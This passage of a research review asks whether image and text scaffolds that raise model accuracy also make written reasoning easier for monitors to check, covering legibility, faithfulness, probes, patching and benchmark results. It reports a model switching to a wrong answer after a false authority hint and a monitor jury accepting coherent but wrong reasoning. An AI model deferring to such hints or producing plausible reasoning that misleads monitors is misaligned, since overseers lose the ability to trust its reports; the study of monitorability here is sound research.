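# Do input scaffolds that boost model accuracy also make its reasoning easier to oversee?

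## What is an input scaffold, and what would make reasoning easier to oversee?

An input scaffold is structure added to a model's input that leaves the problem and its correct answer unchanged. For example, someone who wants a model to count the triangles in a picture might first number every shape or draw a grid over the picture. Researchers use scaffolds with large language models, which take in and produce text, and with vision-language models, which also take in images. Many scaffolds raise accuracy, but it is less clear that they help an overseer, a person or another model that checks how the model reached its answer.

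Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, give a strict version of the definition for images. Adding the marks must not change any object's shape, size or position, the correct answer must depend only on the scene and the question, and the marks alone must not reveal the answer. For a question about triangles, for example, every shape gets a number, not just the triangles. In one of their examples, GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, had to count ellipses. On the plain image, it located shapes by phrases such as "on the left side" and counted one ellipse twice. When each shape had a number, it listed the ellipses by number and got the total right.

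Lines can do a similar job. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade et al., 2025) drew three evenly spaced horizontal lines across an image and told the model to use them to scan the image. In text, a separator after every few items divides a long list into short ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy* (Hasani, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) used this method to break up a large count. Multiple-choice questions put a letter in front of each option so that the model can reply "C". A step template sets the order of work. For example, the counting prompt in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane et al., 2024) tells the model to describe each object and then give the total in square brackets.

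A hint makes a claim about the correct answer, which a scaffold is not allowed to do. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) took a history question that a model had answered correctly and added a line in which a "Stanford professor" endorsed a wrong option. The model switched to that option, although the correct answer had not changed.

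Engineers also use the word "scaffold" for the software around an agent, a model that acts through tools in a loop. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) includes the system prompt, the tool definitions and the registry of subagents in the scaffold, and *Harness Engineering* (2026) uses "scaffold" and "harness" almost interchangeably. This software determines which tools a model can use and when it runs again, whereas an input scaffold changes only the model's input. Unlike training, an input scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, so a researcher can give the same model the same problem with and without the scaffold.

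### From input to answer

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe each layer as a pair of additions to a running total:

vector after layer ℓ = vector before layer ℓ + attention output + MLP output

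Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention component (a "head") computes what proportion to take from each token available to it, then adds in a mixture of their contents in those proportions. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, then transforms each token's vector separately. The numbers computed during this process are the model's activations. They differ with every input, whereas the model's learned weights stay fixed once training ends. The model uses the last layer's output to produce a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

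A vision-language model usually joins a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder cuts the image into patches and turns them into vectors, and a connecting module converts these into a form that the language model can process alongside the words. A scaffold in the text, such as a separator in a list, reaches the language model as a token of its own, while a scaffold in the image, such as a number printed on a triangle, enters as pixels, from which the encoder has to detect it.

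Much of the interest in visual scaffolds comes from binding, which means keeping features, labels and positions attached to the right object. As Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) point out in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, an observer without binding could not tell a picture of a red square and a blue circle from one of a blue square and a red circle. People also make binding errors when they have to look quickly. Campbell and colleagues tested four vision-language models from 2024 on a classic search task. When colour alone set the target apart, the models found it every time, however many distractors surrounded it. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy started near 90% with five objects and fell steeply as more were added. So crowding alone did not cause the errors, which appeared when objects shared features that the models could mix up. A printed number or a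 dividing line might reduce such mixing.

Many models also write a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before the final answer. Users once had to ask for it with a phrase like "think step by step". Developers now train reasoning models to produce it, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Each token in it becomes input for the tokens after it, so the chain of thought can help produce the answer, though the architecture doesn't guarantee that it does.

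### What an overseer can inspect

An overseer can read the written reasoning, look at the activations, or change the input and see how the output changes. The text an overseer reads may not be the raw reasoning, which Li and colleagues distinguish from a provider's summary and from the explanation in a finished report. A summary may leave out the hedges and reversals that a checker would most like to see.

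Legibility is how easily a reader can follow and check written reasoning, whether or not it reports the real cause of the answer. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score it from 0, for gibberish or text in a different language from the prompt, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. Reasoning can score 4 even if it is confused or has no bearing on the final output. Emmons and colleagues separately score "coverage", which is whether the text contains every step a reader would need to reach the same answer. When they deleted steps from good chains of thought, coverage dropped but legibility often stayed high. Five reasoning models averaged between 97% and just under 100% of the maximum legibility score on hard problems they had solved correctly, so a scaffold could add almost nothing to that score on such problems.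 *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report on legibility but define it differently.

Faithfulness is the extent to which a model's written reasoning reflects the computation that produced its answer. Li and colleagues count a reasoning step as faithful only if the model's activations encode the step's content and that encoding helps cause the output. Reading the text cannot establish either condition.

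Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a property of the model's behaviour from what the monitor is allowed to read. The property might be deception or something harmless, such as reliance on a hint. OpenAI stresses that monitorability depends on both the model and the monitor, since a weak monitor may not understand a chain of thought that is clear to a strong one. Li and colleagues also require the monitor to beat a baseline on held-out test cases.

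Reasoning can be easy for a reader to follow but hard for a monitor to judge. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, examine code for security flaws. A jury of three OpenAI models, acting as the monitor, then graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury could see the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Its grades matched the human label 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. In one case, DeepSeek-14B argued that null characters embedded in a string would make a program reserve too little memory for it. The argument was coherent and the jury accepted it, but it was wrong because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character.

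Unfaithfulness does not readily explain that failure, since the jury had the reference answer to compare against. There was also weak evidence that the written reasoning was connected to the computation. When the researchers neutralised a direction in the activations that tracked whether the model identified a vulnerability, the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions (p = 0.051).

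The professor experiment had the opposite result. A monitor correctly identified whether the endorsement had changed the answer in all 22 test cases. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, and seven attempts to find a compact site in the model where the endorsement took effect failed. The behaviour was easy to monitor, but it remained unknown whether the written reasoning was faithful.

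### Probes, attention maps and patching

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as the number of objects in an image, from a model's activations. If the probe works on new inputs, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. In the security study, probes could identify from the activations which reasoning steps DeepSeek-14B had written down, but classifiers that saw only the text did about as well. The model was processing its own written reasoning at the time, so the probes may have detected only the text.

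An attention map shows the weight that a head gives to each token or patch. A patch with a high weight may not have determined the answer, because the head's output also depends on the content at each position, and later layers may not use that output. Barez and colleagues recount a long dispute over whether attention can serve as an explanation at all.

Activation patching copies internal activations from one run of a model into another to test what they cause. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied it to a small vision model they had trained to count black blocks. They ran the model on an image of two blocks and on a copy with one block removed, and it answered 2 and 1. They then copied the activations at one position and one layer from the two-block run into the same place in the one-block run and let the model finish. If the answer changed from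 1 to 2, those activations had carried something the answer depended on.

The patching results contradicted the probes, and a researcher who used only probes would have picked the wrong layers. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the image patches containing blocks with over 90% accuracy, but patching those positions did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse on the same kind of image patch, but patching there flipped the answer, even when the block was present in both images.

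Probes and attention maps record what happens in a run, but a quantity can accompany an answer without producing it, for instance because an earlier computation caused both. To find out whether it produces the answer, one has to change the quantity, hold the rest of the run fixed, and see whether the answer changes too. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the output substantially more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used. One successful patch is still modest evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for several results together, including that patching restores the behaviour, that removing the component destroys it, and that the effect carries over to new examples.

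### Accuracy and checkability

Showing that a scaffold raises accuracy does not show that it makes the model's process easier to check. That would follow only if the gain came through something the overseer can inspect and understand, which may be true of some scaffolds but not others. For example, grid lines might change what the vision encoder extracts from an image, so that the model reaches a better answer while writing the same vague sentences as before. A change can also expose more of the reasoning without changing the answer.

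| | Easier to check | No easier to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy rises** | Numbers on shapes, in a counting task: GPT-5.4 mini gains about 17 points and refers to the printed numbers in 86% of its responses | Grid lines, in a task of predicting how a figure moves: GPT-5.4 mini gains 2 points and never gives a position in grid units |
| **Accuracy does not rise** | A follow-up question after the answer: a monitor predicts the model's behaviour better, and the original answer stands | Grid lines, in the counting task: accuracy falls by about 4 points on average across five models, and the lines give no shape a name |

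The follow-up questions come from OpenAI, which asked its models questions such as whether they had used a hint, then had the monitor read the resulting reasoning. A question asked after the answer is not strictly an input scaffold for the original problem, but it shows that checking can improve without any change in accuracy. The other three cells draw on Chen and colleagues. The 2-point gain is a net four problems out of 200, so it illustrates the top-right cell but is weak evidence about grids. The bottom-right placement is partly an inference, because lines that don't name anything probably give a reader little help in following a count.

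Chen and colleagues also use the simplest measure of a scaffold's effect:

Δ = accuracy with the scaffold − accuracy without it, on the same problems

A problem counts as +1 if the scaffold turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise; Δ is the average. Because only the scaffold varies, a reliable difference shows that the scaffold caused the change in accuracy. It does not show how many answers changed between right and wrong, since a gain of 10 points on 200 problems could mean 20 repaired and none spoiled, or 50 repaired and 30 spoiled. Δ also depends only on final answers, so deleting the recorded reasoning would not change it.

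A single Δ also can't show which part of a scaffold produced the effect. Izadi and colleagues, for example, added lines and an instruction together. In *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026), grid lines alone added between 0.2 and 2.6 points for the three strongest models on a set of board puzzles, and the larger gains came from the coordinate labels around the edge. One variant kept the margin for the labels but left it blank. This format-only control, which has the shape of the scaffold without its useful content, lets researchers separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the changed layout. A Δ near zero is ambiguous too. The model may have tracked the objects well without the scaffold, or its errors may come from something the scaffold doesn't address, such as recognising the shapes.

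## How much do marks, lines and grids on an image raise accuracy?

### Numbered regions

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4V could describe a photograph well but was poor at locating objects in it. Researchers had tried drawing a red circle around a single object. In *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead numbered every region of the image, so the model could answer "9" rather than write the coordinates of a box.

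The method starts with a segmentation model, which outlines regions such as a person, a laptop or a table. A program then prints a number on each region. Numbers at the centre of each region would collide where objects overlap, so the program works from the smallest region to the largest. It excludes any part of a region that a smaller one already covers, and puts the number at the point farthest from the edges of what remains. If the number would hide a very small region, the program places it slightly to one side. GPT-4V then receives the marked image, and the question need not mention the marks.

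Yang and colleagues required the marks to be "interpretable" and "speakable", meaning that the model can both read a mark and write it in its answer. A red circle makes an object stand out but gives the model no name for it. A number usually meets both conditions, though on a page of arithmetic it would be hard to distinguish from the numbers already there. Speakable marks also help an overseer. Each number labels one outlined region, so a reader can see which part of the image a number in the answer refers to.

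Yang and colleagues reported a very large gain on a small sample of photographs from RefCOCOg, a dataset of written descriptions that each pick out one object. GPT-4V located the right object 25.7% of the time when it wrote coordinates and 86.4% of the time when it chose a numbered region. But the two conditions differed in more than the marks. With coordinates, GPT-4V had to produce a box itself, whereas with numbers it picked from regions that another model had already outlined. The quality of those outlines also limited the result. When the researchers used the dataset's own correct outlines instead, the average overlap between the chosen region and the right one rose from 75.6% to 90.1%.

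Two open models of the time, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, could hardly interpret the marks. *VeriWorld* (2026) tested whether more legible marks help by overlaying nine numbered boxes on a simulated kitchen and comparing small labels with larger ones on a contrasting background. Across 12 models, the clearer labels helped those that already had the necessary spatial skill and did little for the rest.

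### Horizontal lines

Izadi and colleagues used three lines to divide the image into four numbered rows, and added a scanning instruction. Neither the lines nor the instruction names any objects. The idea comes from research on human vision, which found that people make fewer binding errors when they attend to one part of a crowded scene at a time. If a model handles one row at a time, it has fewer objects to confuse.

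Izadi and colleagues tested four models on photographs and on artificial scenes, some with flat shapes (2D) and some with rendered solids (3D). Each table cell gives the result without the scaffold, then with it.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, 2D (% correct) | 12.0 → 38.8 | 8.5 → 10.7 | 6.3 → 19.1 | 5.8 → 40.8 |
| Counting, 3D (% correct) | 15.0 → 31.0 | 17.3 → 22.0 | 14.0 → 36.4 | 8.5 → 26.7 |
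| Counting, photographs (% correct) | 29.8 → 35.7 | 2.1 → 6.4 | 29.2 → 31.7 | 18.9 → 17.3 |
| Visual search, 2D (0 to 1) | 0.48 → 0.73 | 0.34 → 0.66 | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.30 → 0.40 |
| Spatial relations, photographs (% correct) | 69.4 → 77.4 | 37.4 → 46.2 | 58.7 → 66.8 | 80.1 → 77.0 |

In the search task, the model had to say whether a target, such as a green L, was present among 20 to 50 objects. A model that always answers "no" would be right on half the scenes, so the score combines accuracy on scenes with the target (V) and scenes without it (I) in a harmonic mean:

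score = 2 × V × I / (V + I)

A model scores zero if it fails completely on either kind of scene. Llama 4 Scout scored close to zero with or without the lines, so they made little difference for a model that could barely do the task.

The gains were smaller and less consistent on photographs, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B got slightly worse on both photographic tasks. Qwen's exact counting accuracy on photographs dropped, but its mean squared error fell from 35.1 to 24.3, and GPT-4o's fell from 37.3 to 6.3. The lines seem to have prevented some very large miscounts without always producing the right total. When the models had to list every object with its shape and colour, Claude improved on both kinds of artificial scene, GPT-4o improved only on the 2D scenes, and Llama did worse on both.

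To see which part of the scaffold mattered, Izadi and colleagues compared several designs with GPT-4o on a subset of the 2D scenes:

| Image | Counting (% correct) | Visual search (accuracy) | Description error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 16.9 | 0.48 | 1.81 |
| Numbered rows | 31.6 | 0.73 | 1.61 |
| Rows without numbers | 19.1 | 0.70 | 1.71 |
| Columns | 16.7 | 0.76 | 2.00 |
| Grid | 17.4 | 0.72 | 2.43 |

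In counting, unnumbered rows gained about 2 points over the plain image, and row numbers added another 12. In visual search, every design gained at least 0.22, and numbering hardly mattered. One plausible reason is that the model can stop searching once it finds the target, but when counting it has to keep track of which parts it has covered. Numbered rows let it do that in writing. The grid helped with search but made descriptions worse, perhaps because it split the scene into too many pieces. Chen and colleagues also found that which mark helped depended on the task, using a different set of tasks that included counting shapes, reading clocks and ranking angles.

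GPT-4o scored lower on all four tasks when asked to "think step by step" about the plain image than when given the lines. Izadi and colleagues argue that written steps can't repair features the model has already mixed up while processing the image. This result fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the scaffold also gave the model a more specific plan than "think step by step" does.

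### Row lists and attention maps

A row-by-row answer gives a reader more to check than a single total. On their project page, Izadi and colleagues show a photograph of strawberries that the model wrongly counted as 10 with the plain prompt. With the lines, it reported 2, 4, 3 and 2 strawberries in the four rows. A reader can compare each number with one strip of the photograph and check that they add up to 11.

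Izadi and colleagues also tested whether such lists were accurate. They gave GPT-4o 2D scenes of 10, 15 or 20 coloured squares. In one condition the image was plain, and the prompt told the model to divide it into four equal horizontal sections and list the objects in each. In the other, lines on the image marked the sections. The prompt explained that a square straddling a line belonged to the section containing most of its area. The lists matched the true contents more closely with the lines than without them, on all three measures the researchers used and at every scene size.

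This is more informative than a rise in final accuracy because it checks an intermediate step against the image. Both prompts included a request for four sections, so the request to work by rows can't explain the difference. But the test doesn't show that a later answer depends on the list. A model could write accurate rows but get its total another way, or reach the right total despite inaccurate rows.

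Qwen2.5-VL-7B's counting results give some reason to worry about the second possibility. With the lines, it counted correctly in 45%, 59% and 77% of 2D scenes with 12, 16 and 20 objects, but in only 13% and 10% of those with 14 and 18. There were four rows, and 12, 16 and 20 are all multiples of four. A model that tended to write the same number for every row would produce this pattern. It would get a total of 20 right even if the rows held 3, 7, 6 and 4 objects. This is only a conjecture, and the model's 41% accuracy on scenes with ten objects does not fit it. An overseer could test it by checking each row's count separately.

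Izadi and colleagues also cite attention maps from the same model as evidence. In their example with lines, the model gave more weight to the matching part of the image as it counted each row. Without the lines, but with the same scanning instruction, its attention was more spread out and its counts for the third and fourth rows were wrong. When the model tried to count everything at once, its attention covered the whole scene.

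The maps show more localised attention with the scaffold in a few examples, but they are weak evidence that this caused the better answers. The row number printed on the image could attract attention when the model writes about that row, even if the objects there don't affect its count. A model can also attend to the right objects and still miscount them. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five circles in an altered Audi logo, then answered "4", the number in the real logo.

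The pattern holds beyond single examples. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) measured how spread out and how fragmented attention was on 3,090 items across three small open models. Neither measure predicted whether the answer was correct, with correlations of −0.012 and 0.001. Yet masking the 30% of image patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in one model and 11.3 in another. So a model may need the patches it attends to, but a neat-looking attention map is a very poor guide to whether it will use them correctly.

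Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, studied cause more directly. They used activation patching to restore a corrupted image's activations in the vision encoder, one position at a time, and calculated how much of the lost score came back:

Γ = (score after restoring − corrupted score) / (original score − corrupted score)

A value near 1 means that restoring this one activation recovers almost the whole effect. The correlation between Γ and how far each image patch overlapped the object in question was 0.062 in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and between about −0.02 and 0.09 in six larger models. Some of the most influential positions lay outside the object. The overlap measure is crude, since a small patch inside a large object gets a low score even if it is in the right place. Still, the result suggests that information about a row may not stay in that row's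 patches.

A better test of the row counts would be to remove one object from the second row and see whether only that row's count falls. Researchers could test each row this way without access to the model's activations.

### Counting with newer models

The models in the line experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and some newer ones count far better without help. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on arrays of up to 60 dots. With no marks, Gemini 3.7 Flash counted every array correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96% right, Claude Sonnet 5 72%, GPT-5 mini 48% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 36%. On photographs with 8 to 80 objects, the highest unaided accuracy was only 52%, by Gemini 3.7 Flash. A scaffold therefore can't raise the strongest model's accuracy on these dot arrays, but it could still help other models, and all of them on messier images.

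Jia and colleagues had each model give the coordinates of every object in an image. A simple program then drew numbered tags at those coordinates and returned the image to the model. This is not strictly an input scaffold, because the marks depend on the model's output, but it shows what happens without a segmentation model to place them. On the dot arrays, tagging raised Flash-Lite's accuracy from 36% to 50% and lowered GPT-5 mini's from 48% to 18%. On photographs with ten objects or fewer, only one of the nine models improved reliably, and on crowded photographs none did.

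Much of the difference came from how accurately the models placed tags. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically placed a tag within 0.2% of the image's width or height from its object, while GPT-5 mini missed by about 4% and often tagged places with no object. In Set-of-Mark prompting, the segmentation model places the marks, which may account for much of the method's benefit.

Even where tagging didn't improve the count, it left a record of which objects the model had counted, missed or counted twice. To test whether the answer came from that record, Jia and colleagues secretly deleted one correct tag before returning the image to the model. Gemini 3.7 Flash tagged the missing object again in 84% of runs, and Flash-Lite did so in 57%. Their final answers matched the number of visible tags in 84% and 87% of runs, respectively. When Flash-Lite failed to restore the tag, its answer tended to fall. GPT-5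 mini restored the tag only a third of the time and often gave a total that differed from the number of tags it had placed. This test provides better evidence than an attention map because the researchers changed the marks and observed the effect on the answer. It also shows that how reliably the marks reflect a model's counting depends on the model.

### Coordinates on a puzzle board

When a model miscounts, it is unclear whether the error comes from poor perception or poor bookkeeping. In *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?*, Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues could separate more kinds of error by using SPaRC, a set of puzzles based on the video game *The Witness*. The model sees a small board and must draw one continuous line from a start point to an exit, without revisiting any point. The line runs around the cells that hold symbols, and each symbol imposes a rule. For example, the line must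 pass through every dot and must separate squares of different colours. The model writes its line as a list of coordinates, which a program can check.

The researchers kept each puzzle the same and added increasingly explicit marks to the image. They tested seven open-weight models on 500 puzzles. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that the four strongest models solved.

| Board | Qwen 3.5 397B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B | GLM 4.6V |
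|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 14.4 | 8.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Letters S and E on start and exit | 32.6 | 23.0 | 9.2 | 2.6 |
| Grid lines and coordinates along the edges | 16.8 | 12.0 | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| Both of the above | 45.8 | 35.0 | 22.4 | 7.6 |
| Coordinates printed in every cell | 47.8 | 40.0 | 25.0 | 12.8 |
| Cell coordinates, and words in place of symbols | 48.4 | 37.6 | 26.2 | 10.6 |
| Text description, no image | 38.0 | 33.9 | 16.6 | 8.4 |

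Qwen 3.5 397B scored 34 points higher with the most heavily marked image than with the original (95% confidence interval 29.4 to 38.6). Most of the gain came from simple marks. The two letters alone added 18 points and the edge coordinates alone added about 2, but together they added 31. This is probably because the model has to find the start and also write its coordinates correctly, and each type of mark helps with only one of these. Printing more coordinates and replacing the symbols with words made little further difference to this model.

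All four models in the table scored higher with the best marked images than with a text description of the same board. But Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2 stayed below 1% on every image, so marks didn't measurably help models that couldn't solve the puzzles without them. The gains also didn't require long written reasoning. Gemma 4 31B gained 24 points although it wrote fewer than about 4,000 tokens per puzzle on the original board, while the two Qwen models, which gained more, wrote tens of thousands.

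### Why a blank margin lowers accuracy

Kaesberg and colleagues found that grid lines without coordinates did little for the three strongest models. When they also added an empty margin, all three did worse than on the original board, and Qwen 3.5 397B fell from 14.4% to 4.4%. Printing the coordinates in that margin raised its accuracy to 16.8%.

The models' errors suggest that this happened because they treated the blank margin as part of the board and counted from the wrong place. With a blank margin, 17% to 46% of the start and exit points they named were one step away from the correct position, compared with 4% to 5% with the numbers in place. Without any margin, the rate was 6% to 14% for the two Qwen models but still 35% for Gemma 4 31B.

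This complicates the use of the blank margin as a format-only control. The numbers appear to raise Qwen 3.5 397B's accuracy by 12.4 points compared with the blank margin, but by only 1 point compared with grid lines and no margin. Most of the 12.4-point gain offsets accuracy lost by adding the margin. For Gemma 4 31B, the numbers added 5 points even over the grid lines, so they did more than offset that loss. A control that keeps the shape of a scaffold may not be neutral, so it helps to also include the unmarked image and a second control.

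### Where the errors go

Kaesberg and colleagues also checked the models' lines for specific faults and averaged the results over all seven models. On the original board, only 11.8% of lines connected the correct start and exit. About 90% did when the cells contained coordinates, with or without words for the symbols. The proportion of lines without gaps rose from 68.2% to 76.3%. Between 60% and 68% of lines stayed off the symbol cells, with no clear trend as the marks became more explicit.

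The models also recognised the board better in a separate test, where they had to transcribe it instead of solving it. Qwen 3.5 397B identified 48% of exits and 21% of breaks in the path on the original image, and all of both on the version with words. That version partly replaces recognising shapes with reading text, which may be easier for these models, since *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) reports dramatic failures at locating cells drawn as filled squares.

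A line is "fully valid" if it connects the right endpoints, has no gaps, does not revisit a point and stays off the symbol cells, whether or not it follows the rules that the symbols impose, such as separating colours. Between the original board and the most explicit ones, fully valid lines rose from 8.9% to roughly 48%. Over the same seven models, average accuracy on the whole puzzle rose from 3.7% to about 18%. Solved puzzles made up about 41% of the fully valid lines on the original board and about 38% on the most explicit ones. The marks helped the models draw many more fully valid lines, but those lines were no more likely to satisfy the symbols' rules. This comparison is rough, because the additional fully valid lines may have come from weaker models or harder puzzles.

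Marking the board changes which errors an overseer should look for. Checking the first and last coordinates would catch most failures on the original board, but on a marked board those coordinates are usually right. The remaining mistakes tend to involve regions, colours and shapes, which take more work to verify. An overseer who still checked only those coordinates would find fewer errors and might conclude that the model's planning had improved more than it had.

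Kaesberg and colleagues acknowledge that the gains are "partly by construction". They designed the marks from the known structure of the board, and each one gives the model something it needs for the task, which involves locating the start and exit, writing coordinates and recognising the symbols. Because each step also builds on earlier ones, they don't treat the sequence as cleanly separating perception from planning. They limit their claims to SPaRC, where a regular grid makes suitable marks easy to choose. In an ordinary photograph, a person or another model would first have to decide what to mark.

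## Does the model's written reasoning use the marks in a way a reader can check?

### The same scene with and without marks

Chen and colleagues also examined what models wrote, to find out whether marks change a model's reasoning as well as its score. Their benchmark, ReGap-Bench, has five tasks with 200 scenes each. The model counts shapes of one class; orders angles, shapes or clocks; or works out where a figure ends up after three moves, such as a rotation, a reflection and a shift.

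A program drew each scene plain, then again with printed numbers, grey shading or faint grid lines, depending on the task. The prompt was identical for every version of a scene, so unlike in Izadi and colleagues' experiments, only the image changed. Over N scenes, the change in accuracy, Δ, equals:

Δ = (answers repaired − answers spoiled) / N

Suppose a model counts the objects in five scenes. It gets scenes 1 and 2 right on the plain images, and scenes 2, 3 and 4 right on the numbered ones. Adding numbers corrected two answers and made one wrong, so Δ = (2 − 1) / 5, or 20 percentage points.

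The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen3-VL-30B and InternVL3.5-38B. The table shows the marks they expected to suit each task.

| Task | Mark | Gain across the five models (points) | What the mark lets a model write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting shapes | A number by every shape | 6.0 to 17.5 | "Shape 7" |
| Ordering clocks | Numerals on the dials | 8.5 to 25.0 | "The hour hand is just past 4" |
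| Ordering shapes by size | Shading | 4.0 to 11.0 | Nothing new |
| Ordering shapes by size | Grid lines | 2.0 to 8.0 | "Three squares wide" |
| Ordering angles | Shading | Small | Nothing new |
| Predicting a moved figure | Grid lines | 2.0 to 5.5 | Grid coordinates |

These gains depended on the kind and number of marks. In the counting task, numbers raised accuracy by an average of 11.3 points and shading by 1.7, while grid lines lowered it by 4.1. In the clock task, models averaged 23.9% with blank dials, 25.3% with two numerals on each dial, 31.8% with four, and 38.0% with all twelve. Across six Qwen3-VL models with 2 billion to 235 billion parameters, numbering raised counting accuracy by 9.0 to 23.5 points, and the gain did not steadily shrink as the models grew.

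Chen and colleagues think that numbers help models keep track of shapes they can already see. In their tests, Claude counted all the shapes in a plain scene correctly 96.5% of the time and classified single cropped shapes correctly 95.9% of the time, but it counted the shapes of a requested class correctly in only 72.0% of scenes.

On these figures, misreading could explain more of Claude's errors than the researchers allow. Scenes contained an average of 3.2 shapes of the requested class. If Claude misread 4.1% of those independently, up to about one scene in eight would contain a misread target, which could account for nearly half of its errors. Mistaking other shapes for the target would add to that share.

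### "Shape 7" and "the one on the left"

Chen and colleagues read 800 counting responses by hand, covering GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on all 200 scenes, with and without numbers on the shapes. They labelled a response "systematic" if it identified shapes by number or by a scheme of rows and columns, and "ambiguous" if it used only phrases such as "top left" or gave no clear reference. GPT-5.4 mini's responses were systematic on 15.5% of the plain images, and 86% of its responses cited the numbers when the shapes had them.

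An invented example shows why this matters to a reader. A picture contains twelve shapes, three of which are triangles, and a model wrongly answers 4. On the plain image it might write:

> There is a triangle on the left, one near the top, one below the circle and one at the lower right. Total: 4.

With numbers, the same mistake might look like this:

> Triangles: shape 3, shape 7, shape 10, shape 7. Total: 4.

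In the first version, "on the left" and "below the circle" describe the same triangle. A reader can find this out only by matching each phrase to the picture, and some phrases may fit several shapes. In the second version, 7 appears twice. A reader can see the double count without the picture, and a short program could catch it too. The model may also avoid the repetition more easily, because the list it has written so far is part of its input.

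Other mistakes take more work to find. If the model lists shape 5 as a triangle when it is a square, the reader has to look at shape 5. To find a triangle the model left out, the reader has to look through all the shapes it didn't list. The largest scenes in ReGap-Bench contain 47 shapes, so finding an omission can take almost as long as counting again.

GPT's writing changed much more than its accuracy. In at least 141 of the 200 scenes, it replaced ambiguous references with printed numbers, while it gave about 34 more correct answers overall. Numbering therefore probably made many responses easier to check without changing whether they were right.

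Gemini was already systematic on most plain images. It numbered the shapes itself in 52% of responses and worked by rows or columns in another 31.5%. Printed numbers raised its accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 17 for GPT. This fits the idea that numbers help most when a model has no scheme of its own, although two models are too few to establish it. When the shapes had printed numbers, all of Gemini's responses used them. This still helped the reader, because a plain image doesn't show which shape Gemini labeled 7.

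### Gains with less to cite

Grid lines let models give exact positions, but not all models did. When predicting where a figure would end up, Gemini gave a measurement in grid squares or coordinates in 51% of its responses and gained 5.5 points. GPT never did, instead using phrases such as "left of P" and "half the size", and gained 2 points.

A net gain of four scenes could easily be due to chance. If the grid had no effect, each answer that changed would be equally likely to change for better or worse. Even if four answers improved and none got worse, a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance one time in eight. If 14 improved and 10 got worse, it would happen more than half the time. All five models gained at least 2 points on this task, so the grid probably helps a little. But GPT's result alone can't show that a model benefits from a grid it doesn't mention.

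Shading is a clearer case of a mark that improved accuracy without making the written reasoning easier to check. Every model ordered shapes by size more accurately with shading, but shading doesn't give a shape a name. The shapes in the ordering tasks already had number labels on the plain images, so shading didn't make it easier to tell which shape the model meant.

In the angle task, shading seems to have helped prevent models from measuring the wrong side of an angle. Claude read one 351° angle as about 10° on the plain image and about 350° with shading. Anyone reading those figures could spot the error. But models often gave only the final order, so Chen and colleagues had to infer wrong-side readings from each angle's place in the ranking. By this estimate, shading cut Gemini's rate of wrong-side readings from 18.4% to 8.5% and left GPT's almost unchanged, at 13.3% and 13.8%.

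The clock task shows that reasoning can become easier to check even if it never cites the marks. GPT gave no time for 34% of the clocks on plain images, but for only 12% when the dials had numerals. In both conditions, about 90% of its answers were within five minutes of the correct time. GPT's written record therefore became more complete, and a reader could compare each answer with a labelled clock. For the other four models, the stated times became more accurate. Gemini's share of correct readings, for example, rose from 58.2% to 82.5%.

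### How much a tool call reveals

Some models refer to part of an image by calling a tool that crops or enlarges it. The model writes the coordinates of a region, often with a reason for looking there, then receives the crop and continues. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this text a scaffold. The model writes it while solving the problem, so it is not an input scaffold, but an overseer can read it much as they would read a printed number in an answer.

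The researchers took 1,000 recorded solutions from a training set. They kept the first passage of reasoning and the crop commands from each, and removed the returned crops, the later reasoning and the final answer. They then had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, answer the questions using different material.

| What Gemini 3 Flash received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question only | 51.2% |
| Question and image | 73.5% |
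| Question and text | 73.1% |
| Question, image and text | 79.4% |

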